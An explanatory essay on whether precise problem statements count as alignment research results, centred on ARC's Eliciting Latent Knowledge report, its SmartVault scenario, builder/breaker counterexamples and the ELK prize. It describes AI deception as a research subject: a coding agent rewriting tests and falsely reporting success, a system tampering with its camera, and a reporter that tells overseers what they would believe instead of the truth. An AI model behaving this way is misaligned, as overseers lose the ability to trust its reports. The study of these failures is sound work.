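# Precise problem statements as research results in AI alignment

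## What is a problem statement in alignment research, and why might it count as a result?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how often it misbehaves, change the training and measure again. A smaller branch, conceptual alignment research, relies mainly on argument and definition, without experiments or finished theorems to check the work. Researchers in this branch describe how future systems could go wrong, try to define terms such as "agency" precisely, and criticise safety methods that nobody can yet test. Some of their work ends in a precisely stated open problem without a solution. It is unclear whether such a statement is a research result, and whether a funder should pay for one.

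The difficulty lies in evaluation. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how other people can judge it. They can judge some work by a metric, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. They can check what Carlsmith calls normal science with experiments and proofs. They can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside this last category because physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual research, and points to the persistent disagreement in philosophy, futurism and politics.

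Alignment researchers also cannot directly observe whether a powerful system would do serious harm once it had the chance, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then have to judge how much the stand-ins reveal. A funder who backs a year of thought about deceptive AI receives a document, with no equivalent of a working chip to inspect, and must find someone able to tell whether the document is any good.

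### The parts of a problem statement

A problem statement specifies what a solver may use, what the solver must produce, and what would count as success or failure. A full one has five parts. The setting is the situation in which the problem arises. The givens are what a solver may assume, such as a training method, a limit on computing power, or people who can answer some questions but not others. The goal is the thing to produce, and the success condition lets a reader decide whether a proposal achieves it. The fifth part explains what counts as a counterexample, a case that shows a proposal fails. This part is easy to leave out, but it matters most where no experiment is possible, because a counterexample is then almost the only thing that can force anyone to give up an idea.

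A problem statement is crisp when informed people agree, in the cases that matter now, whether a proposal succeeds or fails. It need not be fully formal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is a report on how to get a trained model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) have no formal definition of "knowledge", but they go ahead because every approach they know of fails in some case where the model clearly knew better. They also expect to be able to make any vague step more precise if asked, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal in the belief that someone could formalise it.

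Research agendas and definitions resemble problem statements but serve different purposes. A research agenda is a plan of work, and many agendas can address one problem. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists 24 agendas under the problem that human values are hard to specify, and six under the problem that a system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction. A definition fixes what a word means but doesn't set a task. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI agent "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, which helps discussion but doesn't specify what to build or prove. Finding the right definition can itself be hard. *Research Hamming Questions*, a set of prompts for researchers, gives the example of causality, which people felt was important before Judea Pearl and others found a generally useful formulation.

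A conjecture is a claim that its author expects to be true. The standard example is Fermat's assertion that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The author of a problem statement doesn't have to expect a particular answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated research ideas, includes a five-point scale for how verifiable an idea is, and the lowest mark goes to ideas that lack data, metrics, baselines or observable outcomes. Most conceptual problem statements would probably get that mark whether or not they were good, so a scale built for experiments doesn't help separate the good ones from the bad.

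### Sharpening one worry

As stated, the worry that an AI system may hide things from us is too vague for anyone to say what would settle it. Suppose, more concretely, that a company assigns a coding agent (a program that writes and tests software on its own) to repair its payroll system.

The first step is to define hiding as answering falsely. After the job, someone asks the agent whether the repair works, and the agent hides something if it answers yes when the truth is no. People then know where to look and don't have to consider the agent's motives. They can also measure this kind of hiding in part. Bowkis and colleagues cite a figure of 29% for how often GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, falsely reported having completed an impossible coding task. But the new definition doesn't count silence as hiding, even if the agent has also opened a security hole and nobody asks about security.

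But an agent that answers wrongly may be mistaken. To separate hiding from ignorance, the second step also requires the agent to have the information, meaning that something in its own computation tracks the failure and affects what it does. An agent that rewrites the tests to skip the failing payments and then reports success plausibly meets this condition, while one that never ran the tests does not. To keep the condition usable, we also limit it to questions with plain factual answers, such as whether the March salaries went out. This excludes questions with contestable answers, such as whether the new system treats staff fairly, and facts that people lack the concepts to ask about.

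The third step turns the condition into a task. The task is to take a method for training such an agent and find a modified version that needs similar resources, after which the agent never gives a plain factual answer when it has the information that another answer is better. This must hold even for questions that no person can check. Any coherent scenario in which the modified training still produces a misreporting agent counts as a counterexample, however unlikely the scenario, so researchers can independently agree that a proposal has failed. The problem no longer includes probability, so a method that would work in nearly every realistic case fails along with a hopeless one. It no longer includes conduct either, so an agent could answer every question truthfully and still do harm. In this form the problem is close to the one in the ELK report.

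### Two precedents

Mathematicians have long treated posing problems as a contribution. David Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* (1900), a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, gave criteria for a good problem before presenting problems of his own, which became famous as a list of 23. Hilbert wrote that a good problem should be clear enough to explain to the first person one meets on the street, and difficult, "yet not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts". Work on it should also lead to truths beyond the problem itself.

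Fermat's problem was one of Hilbert's examples. It looked very narrow and unimportant, yet it led Ernst Kummer to ideal numbers, and a generalisation of Kummer's work was central to number theory by 1900. Hilbert concluded that judging a problem's value in advance is difficult and often impossible. A funder who had judged Fermat's problem by its apparent importance would probably have turned it down. Hilbert's own list did not meet the standard of clarity throughout. According to ProofWiki's *Definition:Hilbert 23/Historical Note*, four of the 23 problems (numbers 4, 6, 16 and 23) are too vague ever to be called solved.

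The other precedent is the *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*, which ten theoretical computer scientists, among them Richard Karp and Shafi Goldwasser, signed in March 2008 because they felt their field gave such work too little credit. Two other signatories put it online, Scott Aaronson on a blog and Oded Goldreich under the title *On evaluating conceptual contributions*. The ten complained that the committees choosing papers for the main conferences gave the most weight to technical considerations. Among the conceptual contributions that deserved more, they listed the introduction of a new problem with appeal across the field. They argued that conceptual points are neglected because they look obvious once understood, so a reviewer who calls one obvious should have to answer the question "was it obvious to you before reading this article?"

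Some commenters on Aaronson's post disagreed. Gil Kalai and Henry Cohn saw no evidence that committees undervalued concepts, and Paul Beame thought committees were very good at accepting papers that introduced new classes of problems. A commenter who signed as Piotr accepted the complaint and offered an explanation. Reviewers can easily see what a paper achieves when it solves a known open problem. A paper that proposes a new model is riskier to accept because most such models will not last, although many of the field's classics began that way. Submissions had increased without a matching increase in places, so committees favored the safer papers. Anyone distributing a limited budget for alignment research has the same reason to favor safer work.

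### The case for and against

The simplest argument for counting a problem statement as a result is that it lets strangers work on the problem in parallel. Hilbert traced the origin of the calculus of variations to problems such as the line of quickest descent, which Johann Bernoulli publicly posed to the mathematicians of his day. A cryptographer or an economist can do little with a worry about AI, but might make progress on a problem stated in two pages.

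A precise statement also makes failure visible. Someone with a vague idea can always reply that critics have misread it, but when Christiano and colleagues try to make an idea more precise and cannot, they count that as a failure they can learn from. Stating a problem precisely also exposes assumptions. In the payroll case, nobody had to decide whether an ignorant agent "hides" anything until the second step. Sometimes the hidden assumption is that a solution exists at all. Hilbert gave the example of perpetual motion. After many failed attempts to build such a machine, people asked how the forces of nature must be related if the machine is impossible, and that question led them to the conservation of energy.

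*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that making an obscure problem plain to company leaders and officials is "almost as good as solving it". Dai argues that they are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but may well release it if the problem is too obscure for them to notice. This premise is doubtful. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. Dai's "legible" also differs from "crisp", since an official may understand a problem even when no researcher could grade an answer to it.

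However, anyone can write a problem statement, and AI models now help people write them in bulk. In *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (2026), Gunnar Zarncke used such models to try to reduce each open problem in alignment to a proposition that is true or false, with some of the material in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One reader went through the code on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and found that an impressive-looking theorem only showed that a wrong judge can produce a wrong verdict. Zarncke largely conceded this, but maintained that the example still refutes anyone who thinks debate certifies the truth unconditionally. The proof was correct but had very little to do with what makes debate hard.

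Noticing this took a knowledgeable reader with time to spare, and grading such work requires both expertise and time. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research, including deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing, among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Rahul Santhanam remarked in the 2008 discussion that a final judgement on a conceptual contribution can take years or even decades, and few funders will wait that long.

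Worse, a precise statement may pose the wrong problem. Christiano and colleagues, who have reason to defend this kind of work, expect many of the questions in alignment theory to turn out subtly mis-posed or unhelpful. A critic of the 2008 statement who wrote as "Kirk" described one way this happens. While many people are working on a hard problem X, someone changes it to X′, which sounds the same but avoids the fundamental difficulty, and then solves X′ fairly easily.

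I​t seems to me fair to say that these objections bear hardest on a bare statement.

A problem statement that also reports failed approaches, with the counterexample to each, is much harder to write without understanding the problem, and readers can check it case by case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit behind the ELK report, presented its work this way. In the announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described its main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult and important.

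### Three tests and three ways of paying

A precise problem statement can still be a poor one, so it helps to ask whether it is faithful, tractable and important. It is faithful if solving it would relieve the worry that prompted it, tractable if available people and methods can make recognisable progress on it, and important if a solution would noticeably reduce the risk at issue.

The payroll example shows that a problem statement can have one of these qualities and lack another. Suppose we restrict the final version to questions that staff can check by rerunning the tests. The problem becomes more tractable because researchers can measure success, but it is no longer faithful, because the worry was largely about what people cannot check. Importance depends on facts outside the problem statement, such as whether companies will give powerful agents control of things that nobody can inspect.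 Hilbert's criteria cover clarity, tractability and, to some extent, importance. They include nothing like faithfulness, which mathematicians rarely need because a problem like Fermat's does not stand in for a worry about something else.

Funders can support this kind of work through grants, prizes and published calls. A grant pays people in advance, based on a proposal, and they may deliver a problem statement. A prize pays afterwards for entries that meet announced conditions, so somebody must first write conditions that judges can apply. In a published call, the funder names problems or fields and invites proposals, so it has already accepted some view of which problems matter. One example is CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), the French text of a call for an alignment fund from a Canadian research organisation. It covers fields from information theory and cryptography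 to cognitive science, and refers applicants looking for ideas to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The people who compiled those lists influence what applicants propose, even if nobody paid them for that work.

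## How does the ELK report state its problem?

Christiano and colleagues begin by imagining the SmartVault, a building whose security system guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators, such as locks, motors and traps. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they train an AI system to operate them.

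The SmartVault's main component, the predictor, takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the SmartVault carried out those actions. People watch some of the predicted videos and judge whether they look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. To choose its actions, the SmartVault searches for sequences whose predicted videos this second model rates highly. People can therefore judge a plan by its apparent outcome even when the plan is too complicated for them to follow.

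A plan can produce a good video without protecting the diamond. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Scott Alexander's plain-language account of the report, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The SmartVault's search might also find a way to tamper with the camera, since such a plan scores as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras or a guard who visits the room would help for a while, but a capable enough system could defeat all the sensors together, or incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. Christiano and colleagues also want to avoid a permanent contest between the owners and their own security system.

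"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using information the predictor already contains. If the predictor can forecast what a tampered camera will show, it must represent the tampering, or its forecasts would go wrong once the camera stopped showing the real room. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. If the owners could get a truthful answer about whether the diamond is still in the room, they could reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked. The question is only about where the diamond is, so nobody has to decide first whether a machine can lie.

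### Two reporters with the same training loss

The answers come from a second component, the reporter, which is an extra output attached to the predictor. It shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening in the vault. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy questions, where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers so clumsily that people can always label the case correctly. The developers then hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a much stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened.

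To see whether this could fail, Christiano and colleagues need some picture of how the predictor works inside, and they choose a Bayes net. A Bayes net records how uncertain facts depend on one another. Each fact is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. For every node, the net gives the probability of each possible value, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it). Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

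P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Inference means fixing the nodes one has observed and working out how probable the values of the others then are.

Suppose the vault's owner models the situation with a Bayes net of three nodes: theft, tampering, and what the video shows. The owner believes that a theft succeeds one time in ten and that tampering happens one time in a hundred, independently. The video shows a diamond if there was no theft or if there was tampering. The chance of seeing a diamond is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. If the video shows a diamond, the chance that the real one is gone is 0.001 ÷ 0.901, or about one in 900, so the owner reasonably concludes that it is safe. The predictor's net has more nodes. One of them might stand for a pattern of memory accesses that looks harmless to people but disables the camera and opens the vault. When an action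 sequence contains that pattern, inference in the predictor's net gives a theft probability close to 1 but still predicts that the video will show a diamond.

The direct translator and the human simulator are two ways to answer the owner's question. The direct translator converts the values that the predictor has worked out into the owner's terms. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the owner has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator looks through the points until it finds the diamond, then picks the matching value. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, runs them through the owner's net and gives the answer that the owner would reach. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026),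 a paper on training models to behave as they would under stronger oversight, still uses both terms to explain the problem.

The table shows how each reporter answers the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | Label in the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
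| A thief visibly covers the lens and takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond after tampering that no person could detect | None, because nobody can label it | No | Yes |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters match every label in the first three cases, so they have the same loss. They differ only in the last case, which the training data cannot include, so the data does not favor the honest reporter. Nobody knows which of the two training would produce.

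Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because they favour the human simulator. Suppose that in one training case the thief covers the lens and fools the labeller, who writes "yes". The direct translator answers "no", which is marked wrong, while the human simulator predicts what the labeller would think and answers "yes". If this is the only mistake in 10,000 examples, the direct translator's error rate is 1 in 10,000 and the human simulator's is zero, so a training procedure that selects only for low loss will choose the human simulator.

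Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later proved a version of both points. They study idealised agents that act optimally however their surroundings change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. A labeller who is fooled by the same trick every time makes a learnable mistake, because a model can learn to copy it. One who occasionally presses the wrong button does not, and Friedl and colleagues note that honesty may still be rewarded when errors are random in this way. The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the agent or otherwise favour some equally capable agents over others.

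Christiano and colleagues look for that kind of method, and for most of the report they assume that the labels are perfect. They think developers have several promising ways to deal with mistakes. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, train AI critics to point out what a labeller may have missed, or recheck the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. A method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would probably also tolerate a small number of mistakes, but nobody can tell how many until such a method exists.

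### The statement without the vault

An appendix states the problem in general form. A solver starts with the "unaligned benchmark", the system a developer would build without worrying about honesty. It consists of a model M with adjustable parameters θ, a loss function L that measures how badly M performs its task, and a procedure for finding parameters θ* that make L small. The task could be predicting video, labelling images or acting in the world for a reward.

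The solver must supply a modified model, M⁺, and a way to train it that uses a similar amount of computation. M⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as M, except that after producing its other outputs it can answer a question Q in ordinary language. The solver succeeds if the trained M⁺ meets three conditions:

1. It runs in about the same time as the trained M.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as that of the trained M.
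3. When somebody asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than another answer A′.

The limits on time, loss and computation exclude some easy but useless solutions. A developer could make a model honest by making it too weak to have any information to conceal, but its loss would rise. A developer could also have people spend decades checking every forecast, but competitors would sell the unchecked system in the meantime. Christiano and colleagues fear that if the dangerous system is much cheaper or better, somebody will deploy it anyway. They don't specify how close the time, loss and computation must be to the benchmark's, though they hope in a footnote that the extra cost would grow more slowly than the benchmark's cost.

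The third condition is weaker than requiring correct answers. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the owners, M⁺ can answer that the diamond is safe and still meet the condition. M⁺ fails only if it gives a worse answer when it knows a better one, so the meaning of the condition depends almost entirely on what "know" means.

### When does a model know?

Christiano and colleagues list features of a case instead of defining knowledge. If a case has all of these features, it is very hard to deny that the model knew better. In the vault example, the fact in question, Z, is whether the diamond is in the room, A is "yes" and A′ is "no".

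- The question is plainly about Z, something in the real world, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
- The two answers are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them is large compared with any uncertainty or vagueness about it.
- Z has observable effects that people roughly understand, such as an empty pedestal in front of a working camera.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words. It would also answer correctly wherever people could work out Z for themselves, provided that doing so lowered its loss.
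- Z matters for the model's ordinary job, so that the best output would have been different if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes along with Z, and the model has a lower loss because of it.
- In this particular case, that same feature gives the model a significantly lower loss than it would have had if A had been the better answer.

The last item is the hardest to picture. If the thief left a glass copy that reflected light slightly differently from the diamond, no person would notice, but the predictor would get those pixels right because it had kept track of the swap. The same forecast would have been slightly wrong if the real diamond had still been there. If the copy produced exactly the same video as the diamond, the predictor would gain nothing in this case from tracking the swap, and it would be less clear that it knew about it.

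None of these features is necessary for knowledge, and all of them together might not be sufficient. Someone could describe a case with all of them in which the model still doesn't seem to have known, and the two sides would then have to argue about it. Christiano and colleagues accept human judgement as the final arbiter and don't expect a formal definition until somebody solves the problem.

The report has a good reason not to define the problem fully, which is that a full definition would probably lead to a solution. The definition would have to pick out the honest answer for any predictor, however strange its internal workings. That would require a general account of how the predictor's nodes correspond to reality, and of how reality corresponds to the concepts people use. Researchers with such an account could probably turn it into a training signal that rewards the right reporter. The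 report makes a similar point about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. If researchers could fully spell out how to tell a correct interpretation of a model from an invented one, they would have a plausible solution to ELK.

Other fields have worked productively before they had formal definitions. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), an earlier post that describes essentially the same approach, gives cryptography as the main precedent. Early cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn about a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions such as semantic security (roughly, that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents). Christiano concedes that most of theoretical computer science gets through this stage quickly, and calls the statement of the alignment problem "incredibly imprecise".

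A formal definition of ELK appeared before a solution. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, which is a Bayes net whose arrows stand for causes, and call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. This definition is clean and lets them prove theorems, but they have to assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. They ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its own model. Their definition therefore sets aside the difficulty that made Christiano and colleagues doubt that a definition was available. The definition counts against the strongest reading of Christiano and colleagues' prediction, but it fits their reason for making the prediction fairly well.

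### Only straightforward questions

The statement is usable without a definition because, like the payroll example, it covers only questions with plain factual answers. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation, where the right answer must be clear to anyone who understands what has happened.

Several examples in the report show where the boundary lies. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, but tiny machines in his brain caused the choice. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond chance, so "chance" is an acceptable answer to why Bob said it. Now suppose Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris" because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers facts. People would explain this answer by saying that Bob learned it at school, but that explanation is false here, so a reporter that gave it would fail.

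The report treats an old puzzle about identity in the same way. Somebody secretly replaces a chair piece by piece with matching parts. Philosophers can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it is plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The important question is why it still looks normal, since someone must work deliberately to keep it that way through so much interference.

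The restriction makes failures easy to recognise without a theory of knowledge or reference. For example, the reporter has failed if it answers that the diamond is in the vault when the diamond is in a thief's bag.

Christiano and colleagues also think narrow answers might be enough for safety, though they are much less sure of this. An AI system that reliably kept people alive, healthy and free from interference would give them time to work out the harder questions. If it ever became unclear whether people were still alive and well, something would already have gone wrong. The report sketches a procedure in which a person uses narrow questions to choose a trustworthy future self, who chooses a later one, and so on, until someone wise enough can judge the distant future. The procedure relies on strong assumptions, including that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while their AI pursues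 complicated plans. The research doesn't depend on this procedure, because a method that fails on questions about where a diamond is will not do better on subtler ones.

### Three rounds of builder and breaker

The report develops the problem through a game with two roles, both of which one person can play. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder then says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. To win, the breaker must show that the model understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer and knew that it was wrong. The builder can reply that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter. If the reply fails,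 the builder needs a new strategy.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post about the contest that ARC later held, recommends the exercise to newcomers because they have to supply only one move and counter-move and have worked examples to copy.

In round one, the builder suggests training the reporter on easy questions, and the breaker answers with the human simulator.

In round two, the builder tries to collect correct labels for cases that an ordinary observer would get wrong. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator happens to think of three and uses one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer, and training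 on the operator's label penalises it.

The breaker replies with a better simulator, a reporter that reasons within the human Bayes net as thoroughly as it can, like an observer who patiently checks all hundred weaknesses. It finds number 9, because everything the operator did still makes sense within the human picture of the world and the observer would have understood the trick after an explanation. The simulator is wrong only when the predictor also misses the trick, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so the two again have the same loss. Later the SmartVault might exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows. The thorough simulator would miss this because the fact is not in the human net.

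In round three, the builder's natural answer is to improve the human net. AI assistants could help people run experiments, consider new hypotheses and learn what the SmartVault has learned. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this safely, such as debate, or breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Each has problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they all work. People would then understand far more, and could use their labels to catch a reporter that relies on the old human net.

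But the breaker can object that human science may require too much computation. The predictor got its knowledge through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss, whether or not anybody can understand the result. People doing science have to understand each step. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second model might well take far more computation to train. If so, people could not match the SmartVault's predictor within the computing limit, and the bad reporter could reason within the best picture of the world that people can develop under that limit.

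This counterexample depends on the limit on computation. Without the phrase "a similar amount of computation", the breaker would have needed a different argument. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of ARC's contest, asked whether ARC therefore considered the problem solved for developers with unlimited computing power. The reader suspected that there might be other counterexamples that were harder to explain.

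In one more proposal about data, the builder uses gradient descent to search directly for whatever change to the human net helps people predict the videos best. People then answer questions using the improved net. The breaker replies that there may be an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a model uses to describe the world, and the net that predicts best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict very well what the camera will show, but they would no longer have the terms in which they wanted to ask their question.

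Christiano and colleagues use the name ontology identification for the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in some probabilistic model and the difficulty is finding how that model corresponds to the human one. A predictor might model the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social trends without representing any individual person. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy to summarise like this, and they point out that language models already do a lot of internal computation that nobody can interpret. They still don't think the situation is hopeless, because people given the code that runs our universe might recognise themselves in it within a few years, even if writing the code would have taken them tens of thousands of years.

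Better data had failed to separate the two reporters, so the rest of the report looks for differences in how they compute their answers. One proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. This should favor the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which needs a whole model of human thought. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human thought stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world in terms of fundamental physics, even "how many people are in the room?" could need a very long translation, and the penalty would then favor the simulator. Penalties on computing time have a similar problem, though the report treats that counterexample as less conclusive.

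### Why one scenario is enough

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real predictor to be a tidy Bayes net, but the breaker's scenario only has to be possible. They want a training method that works whatever the model has learned, so a single exception would show that a method falls short. A method might work for today's systems and fail soon after AI surpasses people in some important area, perhaps too quickly for anyone to find a replacement. Nobody yet knows how future systems will represent the world, so they would rather not rely on a guess.

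The ELK report adds that it would be strange for a method to work on real, messy systems but fail on a simple Bayes net. A messy system probably does something like Bayes net inference in places, along with much else, and no known method relies on the mess to work. This argument seems reasonable but isn't a proof, because a penalty could fail on an extremely simple predictor for reasons that never arise in practice.

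The standard also makes the work much faster. A researcher can reject an idea in an afternoon with one good story, whereas an experiment might take months and need a model that doesn't exist yet. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, notes that improbable stories count too. Researchers therefore don't have to estimate how likely a story is.

A story can still turn out to be impossible. *My research methodology* includes one about an AI system that predicts everything by simulating physics in fine detail. This turned out not to work, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself. Christiano repaired the story by giving the system a less detailed model that was still alien to people, and the objection it was meant to illustrate still applied.

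The rules are also a little less strict than "any scenario" suggests. Christiano and colleagues ignore reporters that answer every question correctly except when the year is 2022, when they say "banana", because they expect ordinary training methods to discourage something so arbitrary. This is sensible, but someone has to judge which bad reporters are too arbitrary to count. One commenter on Christiano's earlier post asked what makes a story "plausible" and noted that the answer changes the whole method. With a loose standard, the method becomes general paranoia, and with a strict one, it comes close to asking what will probably happen.

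The same informality makes ELK much less precise about success than about failure. A breaker can show that a strategy fails, but a builder has no equivalent way to show that one works. The goal in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* is a strategy for which ARC can't think of any counterexample, so whether a strategy succeeds depends partly on how hard ARC has searched for counterexamples and how imaginative its researchers are. This does little harm while no proposal has survived, but it would begin to matter once a good one arrived. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

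### A more precise version of an older problem

The ELK report presents its problem as one that others had already studied. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation, had written about ontology identification for years, and the report says that readers who find ELK important should give them significant credit. It considers John Wentworth's "pointers problem", which asks what in the world corresponds to the variables in an agent's model, to be essentially the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had also described a counterexample that is essentially the same as the human simulator, in a discussion called "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger".

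The ELK report claims to state its problem more precisely than earlier work did. Earlier writers often asked how an agent should carry over its goals when its picture of the world changes, and they focused on strange borderline cases. The ELK report starts from a model trained by gradient descent, asks only about clear-cut cases such as whether a diamond is missing, and limits the resources a solution may use.

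Christiano and colleagues stated the problem more precisely than Yudkowsky had, which let them show that cleaning up the data could not solve it by itself. They assumed perfect labels and showed that the two reporters still had the same loss. Yudkowsky's version relied heavily on flawed labels, since the best way to predict which button a person will press is to model the person, mistakes included. A reader of that version could reasonably conclude that better labels would solve the problem.

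## What did the ELK prize pay for, and what came back?

ARC published the ELK report in December 2021. In January 2022 it began offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 to people who could play the builder well, with a deadline of 15 February. ARC asked for a training strategy that survived every counterexample it had described so far. The strategy did not have to solve the problem, but the breaker would have to add something new to the imagined world to defeat it.

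Checking a strategy against a list of known counterexamples takes much less work than searching for every possible one, and a newcomer can do a good part of the checking before submitting.

A strategy that met this standard would earn $5,000. The top award was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea. ARC would pay intermediate amounts for promising ideas it already knew, and for new counterexamples or clarifications of the problem. It included known ideas because a major aim was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find researchers whom ARC might hire.

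If several people submitted similar ideas during the contest, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, which joined the list that later entries had to overcome. ARC had already done something similar in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, posted on 31 December 2021 in reply to readers' ideas. ARC gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest, and added the relevant counterexamples to the list.

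ARC kept the final decision and warned that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise. Anyone unsure whether a proposal qualified could email an outline. ARC would try to reply, saying either that it qualified, that it might qualify with more work, or that nobody at ARC could understand it.

### What a strategy had to survive

ARC summarised its counterexamples as nine features of a possible world. Entrants had to propose a strategy that would work even in a world with all nine, or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

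- *Honest translation may be slow.* To answer one question about the room, the direct translator might have to read a fixed share of the predictor's net, say a tenth, however large the net becomes. The human simulator works in the smaller human net and stays fast, so a reward for quick answers would favour it.
- *The model may know what a person will believe before it knows the truth.* It could work out that the camera will show a normal room, and that the owner will therefore be satisfied, before it works out where the diamond is. A developer can't then catch the human simulator by penalising reporters that rely on the later steps of the predictor's computation.
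- *No later check may reveal the tampering.* The SmartVault might have cut the camera and the actuators off from the real room and connected them to a convincing simulation. Whatever the owner tried next, everything would look normal.
- *Undetectable tampering may have nothing in common with the detectable kind.* People could not collect examples of clumsy tampering and expect a model trained on them to recognise the skilled version.

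The last two features rule out two hopes behind the readers' early proposals: that another sensor or experiment would show something was wrong, and that covert tampering would resemble visible tampering.

ARC also told entrants that when a proposal trains a model to minimise some loss, the breaker usually imagines a model that minimises exactly that loss by whatever means work best. The builder must then explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the approach is safe even if it does. ARC was most interested in methods based on the model's structure as well as its behaviour, and said it would hold other proposals to a higher bar.

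### What ARC paid

By 14 January, a month after the report came out, 25 people had submitted 30 proposals. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) announced $70,000 in awards, and Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

*ELK prize results* (ARC, 2022) reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The proposals included tricks, perspectives and counterexamples that were new to ARC, but none won the $50,000 award, apparently because ARC thought no entry deserved the full amount.

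The first 30 proposals earned an average of about $2,300 each, counting those that won nothing, while the remaining 167 averaged about $1,200. Perhaps the first entrants were already familiar with the subject. Later entrants may have repeated ideas for which ARC had already posted a counterexample. ARC may also have become stricter. It says its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, but doesn't say in which direction.

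### A reporter that another AI can use

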